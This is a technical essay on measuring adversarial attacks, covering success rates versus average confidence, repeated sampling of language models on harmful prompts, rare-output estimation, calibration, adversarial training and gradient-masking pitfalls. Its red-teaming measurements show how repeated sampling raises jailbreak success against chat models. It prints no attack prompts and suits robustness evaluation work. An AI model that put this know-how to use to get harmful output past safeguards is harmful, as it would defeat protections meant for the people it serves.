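The bounds apply to classifiers that always output their most probable class. A language model computes a logit for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and converts the logits to probabilities with softmax. It then usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it.

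If the target is one exact output, pᵢ is the chance that a single sample from input i produces it. The expected success rate for one sample per input is (1/n) Σ pᵢ, which is A. The observed rate varies around that value. With 1,000 inputs that each have a 0.001 chance of success, A is 0.001, but taking one sample from each gives no successes about 37% of the time. Computing A directly from the model's probabilities avoids this sampling noise.

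The equality fails if other outputs would also count as successes. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same information, but the probability of the first sentence doesn't include the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they use the probability of a specific response as a stand-in for that of a whole class of responses. Computing it takes only one pass through the model, but it can be far lower than the probability that the model gives any equivalent answer. They therefore also sampled 100 or more responses per query and counted those that contained a keyword, which takes much more computation and can't detect probabilities far below 1 in 100.

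Other researchers use a second model as a judge of which responses count. The judge's mistakes then enter the success rate. If the true rate is α, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

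### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If attempts on one input are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this chance over many inputs depends on how p varies between them, so A alone doesn't determine it. A is 0.1 in all four rows below.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries |
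|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every input | 10% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 0.2 | 10% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.2 on half the inputs, 0 on the rest | 10% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 on a tenth of the inputs, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A limits the success rate over k tries to between A and 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. The rate can't fall below A because extra tries never lower it. It reaches the upper limit only when every input has the same p. Any variation in p lowers the rate, because extra tries help less on an input that would probably succeed anyway.

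Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the same formula to explain why failure rates shrink at different speeds. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the average failure rate over a set of problems often shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. They prove that, under mild conditions, this power law occurs exactly when the density of single-attempt success probabilities p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Inputs with tiny chances of success keep the average failure rate up long after the easier ones have succeeded. The evenly spread row in the table is the case b = 1, where ten times as many tries cut the failure rate to roughly a tenth, from 24% to 2.5%.

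The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On the harmful prompts, one model's success rate, that of Llama 3 8B, rose faster than the power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the sampling budget, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the rise.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that similar averages can accompany very different repeated-attempt results in real models. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 responses for each prompt and setting. The average success rate for one response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and those small increases matter most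 under repeated sampling.

They use this to criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per prompt, and the second from a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. We therefore can't tell from the two rates which attack is stronger.

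When an attacker makes one attempt on each of many inputs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. In this case, variation between inputs raises the risk for a given average. The risk is 88% with 20 inputs at 0.1 each, and 89% with ten at 0.2 and ten at 0. When all the probabilities are small, the aggregate risk is close to 1 − exp(−nA), so it depends almost entirely on the number of inputs n and the average A. The average is therefore a much better predictor of success for one attempt on each of many inputs than for many attempts on the same input.

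### Success rates too low to observe

A researcher who takes only a few samples per input can easily record a success rate of zero when the true rate is small but not zero. To measure how much this matters, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful queries to five models and compared one greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, with 10,000 sampled responses.

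| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can depend on the number of samples per query. The larger Llama model at first produced harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query it had done so for more queries.

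The right-hand column is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors were independent, about 63% of queries would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the model never produced any. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. The increases probably largely reflect real rare outputs, but the exact percentages are reliable only if the judge's false-positive rate is very low.

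Drawing 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so they also used importance sampling, which samples from a modified model that produces the output more often, then weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.001 in the original model and 0.2 in the modified one. In 500 samples, the modified model produces it about 100 times, and each occurrence counts as 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The estimate is 100 × 0.005/500 = 0.001. In 500 samples from the original model, the output would appear 0.5 times on average. On their benchmarks, importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

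Jones and colleagues used a small set of queries to predict the probabilities of rare behaviour in a much larger set. Their predictions included the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, which is the curve G(t) from earlier. They compared a log-normal distribution fitted to all the observed probabilities with a line fitted only to the ten highest, after a transformation that makes the extreme values fall roughly on a line. The log-normal predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, and those from the ten highest values by a factor of 6 or 7. The ordinary cases evidently contained little information about the extreme ones. They assumed that both sets came from the same source, so an attacker who adapts to the model could make the predictions worse.

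Near-misses were a poor guide to rare successes in a related experiment. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a small model's top output on random inputs. The model always gives its top token, so this is a success rate and not an average probability. The true rates, which the researchers measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few to expect even one success.

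The simplest method was to record the logit margin on ordinary inputs, fit a normal distribution to it, and estimate how often the margin exceeds zero. This did barely better than using the same constant for every token. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did best. Wu and Hilton tested only models with one to four layers, on artificial inputs whose tokens were independent, so the margin might be more informative in other settings. Still, the result suggests that average closeness to success can be a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds.

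Such estimates are hard to judge because an estimate of zero can be only slightly wrong in absolute terms but infinitely wrong in proportion. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so they adjusted the estimates using known true values before scoring them.

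Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given that the previous step happened. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new estimator beat the strongest existing one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. The older estimator could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

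## Why do models with the same success rate give different confidence?

Two models can give the same wrong labels to the same images with very different confidence, because target-class probability depends on how far apart the logits are as well as on which one is largest. Sometimes the difference in confidence means an attack can push one model further than the other. Often it reflects only the scale of the logits, which depends on training and architecture and can be changed with one line of code.

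### Changing the temperature

Suppose an attacker makes two attempts on a three-class model, and both altered images produce logits of 4, 2 and 0. In the first attempt the target class has the 4, so the attack succeeds. In the second it has the 2, so the attack fails. Dividing every logit by a temperature T before softmax gives:

| Temperature | Target probability, success (C) | Target probability, failure (F) | Full average (A) | Success rate (S) |
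|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.492 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.407 | 50% |

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so S stays the same. As T approaches zero, the target's probability approaches 1 in every success and 0 in every failure, so C approaches 1 and A approaches S. As T grows, every probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so C and A do too. An engineer could therefore choose T to give C any value between 1/K and 1 without changing any predicted label.

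Temperature can even change which of two attacks on the same model has the higher full average, A. Suppose one attack on a two-class model succeeds on every image, with the target logit 0.5 above the other logit. A second attack succeeds on 70% of images, with the target logit 10 above the other, and fails on the rest, with the target logit 10 below. At a temperature of 1, A is 0.62 for the first attack and 0.70 for the second. At a temperature of 0.25, A is 0.88 for the first and still 0.70 for the second.

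S is sure to stay the same only if the altered images stay the same. If the attacker reruns the attack on the rescaled model, an extreme temperature can disrupt the search, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. For example, at a very low temperature, the probability of the current label can be so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. The model then looks robust, but an attacker who can read the logits can search at a temperature of 1 and use the resulting images against the rescaled model, since the labels are the same at both temperatures. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, uses AutoAttack, a group of four attacks, one of which includes a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

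### Calibration on ordinary data

A temperature of 1 has no special status, so researchers often choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy. A model is calibrated if a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, you sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

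Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 at a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The first group has an accuracy of 0.8, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The second group has an accuracy of 0.6, so it has no gap. ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. Fitting a single temperature on held-out images reduced these to 1.3% and 2.0%. They argued that once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. Calibration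 was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown causation.

Logistic regression can be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data, according to a result cited in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so overconfidence isn't limited to large networks that have memorized their training data. The review also cites evidence that a model's structure matters more than its size for calibration, and that some recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites both the 2017 finding and the later evidence that vision transformers are better calibrated than convolutional networks.

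Some newer image models are instead underconfident, as Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* when they compared three newer designs with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 against 0.021. The researchers left the cause open, but when they retrained some of the models on medical images, higher error again went with worse calibration. They took this as a sign that training matters more here than architecture.

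An attack could therefore produce the same margins relative to each model's clean margins and still have a lower C on an underconfident new network than on an overconfident old one. Fitting a temperature to each network would remove some of that difference.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over to attacked inputs

Calibration describes accuracy over a population of inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the temperature and those used to test it come from the same distribution. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for inputs that the model gets wrong.

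Among successful attacks, accuracy is zero at every level of confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is therefore the bin's mean confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) over the successes equals C. If C is 0.9, the model has a calibration error of 90% on those inputs, however well calibrated it was on clean ones. A confidence of 0.9 on an attacked image therefore doesn't mean the label has a 90% chance of being right.

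In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, all four model configurations had an ECE below 4% on clean pages, and ECE rose for all of them when an attacker planted content. In one case, planted evidence left the model with 36.60% accuracy and 75.99% mean confidence, so its ECE was at least 39%, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two. Under attack, confidence stayed close to accuracy in some low-confidence bins, but the high-confidence predictions, which a system is most likely to act on, were unreliable.

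Recalibrating on clean data may not help even with ordinary changes to the input. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet images and tested the models on images with blur, fog and other corruptions. For one newer model, EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. Adversarial inputs, unlike these corruptions, are chosen to defeat the model, so there is even less reason to expect clean calibration to hold for them.

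### Are adversarially trained models less confident because they are more robust?

Adversarially trained models usually have lower confidence than normally trained ones. The largest comparison here, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), covers 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench and normally trained models of the same architectures. Grabinski and colleagues attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD) and with Squares, which makes random changes until the label flips.

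The table shows how well confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions for four of their CIFAR-10 models. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the wrong predictions tended to have higher confidence.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Normal | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
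| WideResNet-28-10 | Normal | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Under PGD, the normally trained models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and adversarial training reversed this. Squares affected the normally trained models much less, probably because the attack stops once the label flips and so rarely produces a confident error. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained models overfit to attacks like those in their training, so the PGD scores may overstate how reliable their confidence would be under a new kind of attack.

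The study also reports that the adversarially trained models were better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.19 on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with 0.67 for the normally trained ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to believe. The gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident bin is at most the share of wrong answers in it, so overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's error rate, and the normally trained models had clean error rates between about 4% and 24%. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent gives most of the weight to the worst bins, which might explain the number.

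*RobustBench* reports the opposite ordering. Its models trained against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average ECE of 21%, close to Grabinski and colleagues' 19%, but its normally trained model had an ECE of only 4%, in line with the 3% to 5% that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had found on the same dataset. Most of the robust models were underconfident, and their best temperature was below 1, so their logits were too small. Adversarial training therefore does reduce overconfidence, but it often lowers confidence too much on clean images.

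Fitting a temperature to each model greatly reduced the difference in ECE between the robust models and the normal one, but did not remove it. Much of the low confidence therefore came from the scale of the logits. RobustBench found that models trained against L₂ attacks could be better calibrated than normal models before rescaling, but not after.

A model can also have low confidence without being robust. Grabinski and colleagues describe a design that normalizes the features and weights in its final layer. If both have length 1 and nothing rescales the result, every logit lies between −1 and 1, and with ten classes no probability can exceed about 0.45. Models of this design had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training, but the normally trained one had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

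A linear approximation, similar to one in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019), shows why a change of scale doesn't help. Write g for the true class's logit minus a rival's, and ∇g for the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels. An L∞ attack can reduce the gap by about ε‖∇g‖₁, where ‖∇g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it needs a budget of roughly

ε ≈ g / ‖∇g‖₁

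Halving all the logits halves both the gap g and its gradient, so the required budget stays the same. A model becomes more robust when the gradient shrinks by a larger factor than the gap does.

Adversarial training shrinks the logits and also changes which images a network classifies with high confidence. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had smaller top logits and smaller gaps between the top two, and they tended to be most confident on images of objects against plain backgrounds. The researchers ranked the test images in each class by confidence, then counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum possible. This happened for 11.8% of images when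 an adversarially trained network was compared with a normal one, but for only about 1.1% when two adversarially trained networks were compared.

A change of temperature is unlikely to reorder images that much. Some of the reordering may come from the adversarially trained networks recognizing fewer images, since their accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 94.5% for the normally trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were also less confident on clean images, but their confidence was more informative about robustness. A large logit gap was a strong sign that an image would withstand an attack in these networks, but not in the normally trained ones.

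In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training also makes confidence harder to manipulate. They measure how far an attacker with a given budget can raise or lower the entropy of a model's output, which is highest when all classes have equal probability. Their theory and their tests on RobustBench models both suggest that adversarial training narrows this range. The range is closer to a test of robustness than average confidence is, but it also depends on the logit scale. A very high temperature would make every output nearly uniform, leaving the attacker little room to change the entropy.

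Adversarial training may also fail to correct some errors in confidence, because it concentrates on inputs that get the wrong label. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), one perturbation made the network label a photograph of a Samoyed as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. Another perturbation with the same budget left the label correct but reduced the network's confidence in it to 2.3%. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the label.

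### Why ReLU networks can be confident far from their training data

A network's architecture can produce high confidence without any attack. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as you like.

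The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one for good.
3. In that last region each logit has the form aα + b, with its own slope a. The logit with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other by an amount that grows with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

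If the two largest slopes are 0.3 and 0.2 and the constants are equal, the margin is 0.1α. At α = 100 the margin is 10, and with two classes the confidence is 0.99995. Temperature scaling divides the margin by T, but the model still reaches the same confidence when α is T times larger. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. In RBF networks, confidence instead approaches 1/K far from the training data.

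The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so α can't grow forever. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit reduces confidence by scaling up random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then moving the pixels back into the allowed range. Normally trained networks still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset.

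Adversarial examples lie close to real images, so the theorem can't explain their confidence by itself. It does show that an input can get high softmax confidence without resembling anything in the training data. Training can lower this confidence within the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the most confidently classified images they could find near each one. On CIFAR-10, the mean top probability barely changed on clean images, from 0.949 to 0.948, but fell from 1.000 to 0.633 on images attacked with PGD. On attacked images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 1.000 to 0.369.

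These averages include every attacked image, so they aren't the same as C. But they are good evidence that a model's confidence under attack can fall for reasons other than logit scale. A higher temperature would have lowered confidence on the clean images too.

### Label smoothing and the number of classes

Label smoothing trains a model toward a target slightly below the usual 100% for the correct class. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 above the rest, whereas without smoothing a larger gap always lowers the loss. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) treats both smoothing and logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits directly, as ways to imitate the small logit gaps of adversarially trained models.

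Smoothing tends to reduce C by making the logits smaller, but it doesn't cap confidence at 91%, because an attack can produce larger logit gaps than the network learned on its training images. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that smoothing can also mask a model's gradients, so that gradient-based attacks fail and the model looks more robust than it is. According to Seguin and colleagues, several earlier studies had found that smoothing alone protects against only a few attacks. So a smoothed model could have a lower C and a lower measured S than an ordinary one and still be just as easy to fool with a better attack.

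The number of classes affects confidence because softmax divides the probability among all of them. If the target's logit is m above each of the other K − 1 logits, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ)

With a logit margin of m = 5, this gives 0.993 for two classes, 0.943 for ten and 0.129 for a thousand. In real networks the other classes are rarely all tied, so the effect is usually smaller. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) finds that the highest probability also falls as classes are added when the logits are random.

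A strong attack can overcome this effect. On clean images, Hein and colleagues' normally trained networks had a mean top probability of 0.949 for CIFAR-10 and 0.751 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Under PGD, the means were 1.000 and 0.999. The number of classes therefore matters most when an attack produces small margins.

### Which comparisons between models are still valid?

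Success rates can be compared between models with different logit scales, as long as the attack works properly on both. A researcher who finds a lower rate on one model should check whether masked gradients or an extreme temperature made the attack's search fail.

Average confidence is easier to compare after a common recalibration. The researcher fits a temperature for each model on the same clean images, then recomputes A and C for the attacked ones. For C, it also helps to use only images on which the attack fooled both models. This removes differences that come purely from logit scale, but the result still depends on several assumptions:

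- The models have the same classes. Recalibration doesn't undo the effect of having more of them.
- One temperature is enough to calibrate each model. Hekler and colleagues found that the Swin Transformer barely improved with temperature scaling, and RobustBench's robust models still had higher ECE afterwards.
- The models have similar clean accuracy. A calibrated model's mean confidence on clean images roughly equals its accuracy, so Seguin and colleagues' two kinds of network would differ by about 20 percentage points before any attack.

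Even when these assumptions hold, recalibration only puts the models on a common scale, which the researcher has set using clean data.

Researchers can compare models without a common scale by ranking an attacked image's logit margin against the same model's margins on clean images it labels correctly. If the attacked image's margin is larger than 90% of those margins, the model's error has a larger margin than 90% of its correct answers on clean images. Temperature doesn't change the rank because it divides every margin by the same number.

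Ranking inputs by probability is less safe, because temperature scaling can change their order when there are three or more classes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions, which is true of the classes for a single input. Suppose a ten-class model gives one image a top logit of 3, a second of 2 and eight of −10, and gives another image a top logit of 3 and nine of 1. The first image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.73 compared with 0.45), but the second has the higher confidence at 0.25 (0.997 compared with 0.982). Temperature could therefore shift the separation scores in Grabinski and colleagues' table somewhat, although a shift from 0.094 to 0.959 would be hard to produce that way.

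Comparing ranks across models assumes that the clean images are the same and that each model's margins on them are a fair baseline. An attacked image can rank high because the attack produced a large margin or because the model has small margins on clean images. Ranks also don't distinguish between attacks that produce larger margins than every clean image, because the share of clean images with smaller margins is 100% for each of them.

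## How does the average change with the attack's budget and objective?

A larger budget allows every altered image that a smaller one allows, so on a fixed model the highest achievable target-class probability can't fall as the budget grows. The probability that an attack actually produces can fall, because its search may miss the best image. The average also depends on the attack's objective and when it stops.

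This example uses invented numbers for a two-class model and three images. The target's logit starts 1, 3 and 8 below the other logit on the three images, and an attacker can raise it by 1 per unit of budget. One attack always uses its whole budget, and the other stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

| Budget | S, both attacks | A, whole budget | C, whole budget | A, stops at flip | C, stops at flip |
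|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both attacks have the same success rate at every budget, but at a budget of 20 one produces twice the confidence of the other. Even for the attack that spends its whole budget, C can dip when a hard image only just flips to the target class, as it does here between budgets of 7.9 and 8.1, where C drops from 0.996 to 0.84.

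### One perturbation for many views

Green and colleagues measured how the full average changes with the budget when one perturbation has to work on many images. They used 1,210 rendered images of 121 objects, building the perturbation on half of them and testing it on the other 605. The classifier was MobileNetV2, a compact network with a thousand classes, and they drew the target class at random for each trial. They compared their view-invariant attack with the iterative gradient sign method, running each for 20 steps.

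| Budget | Iterative, training images | View-invariant, training images | Iterative, unseen images | View-invariant, unseen images | Lowest possible S, view-invariant, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 52% |
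| 15 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 42% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0% |

The last column gives the lower bound on the success rate, S ≥ 2A − 1. Even the best average on unseen images, 0.76, guarantees a success rate of only 52%.

The paper doesn't state the unit of the budget. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024), the untargeted forerunner of this study, describes a budget of 15 as a 15% noise level. If the unit is the same, the budget of 10 at the peak allows a change of about a tenth of the pixel range, roughly six times the 4/255 that researchers often allow on ImageNet.

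On the training images, the two attacks look almost equally strong, and the iterative one is ahead at the smallest budgets. On unseen images, the iterative attack's average never exceeds 0.29. In the earlier study, this attack made a separate perturbation for each training image. If it did the same here, the optimization was easier on those images and less likely to produce a pattern that works from other angles.

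The researchers also average each attack's target-class probability over all the budgets. On unseen images, the average is 0.41 for the view-invariant attack and 0.13 for the iterative one, with a p-value of 0.0095 for the difference. A one-sided t-test on the nine published averages, including the zeros at a budget of 0, gives almost exactly this p-value, so the researchers probably treated the budgets, not the images, as the sample. The result depends on which budgets they chose, and a few more budgets of 30 and above would have narrowed the gap.

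Green and colleagues also claim a top-1 success rate above 95% for most budgets, but readers can't check this because their tables give only softmax averages. The claim is plausible for the training images. "Most" of eight budgets is at least five, and the fifth-highest training average is 0.88. That is compatible with a 95% success rate if C, the average target-class probability over successful attacks, is no higher than 0.93. On unseen images the fifth-highest average is 0.32, so C could be no higher than 0.34, which is possible with a thousand classes but unlikely.

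Confusion between the two measures may have started with the earlier study by Ergezer and colleagues, which labels one table "average accuracy" and reports values such as 0.13 and 0.35 for 25 images. Accuracy on 25 images must be a multiple of 0.04, so these values are probably mean probabilities or averages over several runs.

### Why a larger budget can lower the average

On the training images, the view-invariant attack's average falls from 0.97 at a budget of 5 to 0.16 at 50. Any perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so if both runs had the same target, the attack at 50 failed to find a perturbation as good as the one it found at 5. Green and colleagues report the decline but don't establish which of several possible causes explains it.

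One is the size of the steps. The attack's update rule is

δ ← Clip(δ − ε · sign(∇L))

where δ is the perturbation and L is the loss for the target class. Every step moves each pixel by ε, the full budget. If the rule also clips the perturbation at ±ε, a pixel that starts near zero can only reach about −ε, 0 or +ε, however many steps the attack takes.

Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit margin is 3 − |x − 4|, where x is the change to some group of pixels. The margin is −1 with no change and peaks at 3 when x is 4. With a budget of 5, the attack can try −5, 0 and 5. The best is 5, which gives a margin of 2 and a target probability of 0.88. With a budget of 50, it can try −50, 0 and 50. The best is 0, which leaves the pixels unchanged and gives a probability of 0.27. Steps of 1 would find the peak, where the probability is 0.95, under either budget. The attack also returns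 its last perturbation rather than its best, so it could do even worse.

The paper leaves some doubt about this explanation. Its pseudocode uses a second symbol for the step size and gives no value for it. Ergezer and colleagues also step by ε but clip the perturbation at a separate limit, so ε is not strictly a budget.

Another possible explanation is the limited range of pixel values. A white pixel, for example, can't get any brighter. With a large budget, many pixels reach the end of their range, so a shared perturbation changes each image differently, depending on how bright the image was.

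Heavy noise may also push images toward a class that nobody chose. The untargeted results are consistent with this. On unseen images, the untargeted version of the view-invariant attack cut the true label's mean probability to 0.002 at a budget of 3 and kept it below 0.006 at every larger budget, including those where the targeted version no longer worked well. In an extreme case, the untargeted one-step attack left the true label with less than 0.001 on unseen images at a budget of 50, while the targeted version gave the target 0.00 at every budget. The targeted and untargeted runs used separate perturbations, so the untargeted results don't show where the missing probability went in the targeted runs.

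Some of the smaller changes could come from the choice of target, since some targets are much harder to reach than others and the paper doesn't specify whether every budget had the same ones. Rerunning the attack at a budget of 50 with the same targets and much smaller steps would resolve most of this uncertainty. If the training average returned to 0.97, the step size caused the drop.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

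Some attacks have low confidence by design, because they look for the smallest change that flips the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced one of the best known, as a way to measure how robust a network is. For a two-class linear model with logit margin g(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary has an exact formula:

r = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖²

A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool repeats three steps:

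1. It approximates the network by a linear model around the current image.
2. It finds the nearest boundary of that linear model and moves the image there.
3. It checks the label, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that it stops as soon as the label changes.

An image exactly on the boundary is a tie, so in practice the attack goes slightly further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the final image as x + 1.02r, an overshoot of 2%. In the linear case, this leaves a margin 2% as large as the original, but in favor of the wrong class. If the original margin was 5, the new one is 0.1, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.525. With an overshoot of 50%, the probability would be 0.92. The success rate would be 100% either way, so C mostly reflects the overshoot, a constant that the attack's designers picked.

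C also depends on the size of the last step. Suppose an attack raises the margin by 0.5 at each step and stops at the first flip. Its final margin is between 0 and 0.5, and if it is uniformly distributed over that range, C is about 0.56. Under the same assumption, an attack with steps of 5 has a C of about 0.86. The second attack has a higher C only because it overshoots the decision boundary by more.

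Stopping early makes sense if the researcher wants to know how much change an attack needs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the change needed for a 90% success rate, which doesn't involve the model's confidence. They set a budget too large to limit the attack, take small steps, and stop each attack when the label flips.

On photographs of seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, fooling an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, required a mean squared change of 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, or a typical change of about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Fooling an adversarially trained EfficientNet required 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, or between six and seven levels. At 400 × 400 pixels, the typical change fell to about a tenth of a level for the CLIP classifier and just over one level for the EfficientNet. Making a classifier choose a particular wrong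 class required only slightly larger changes than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

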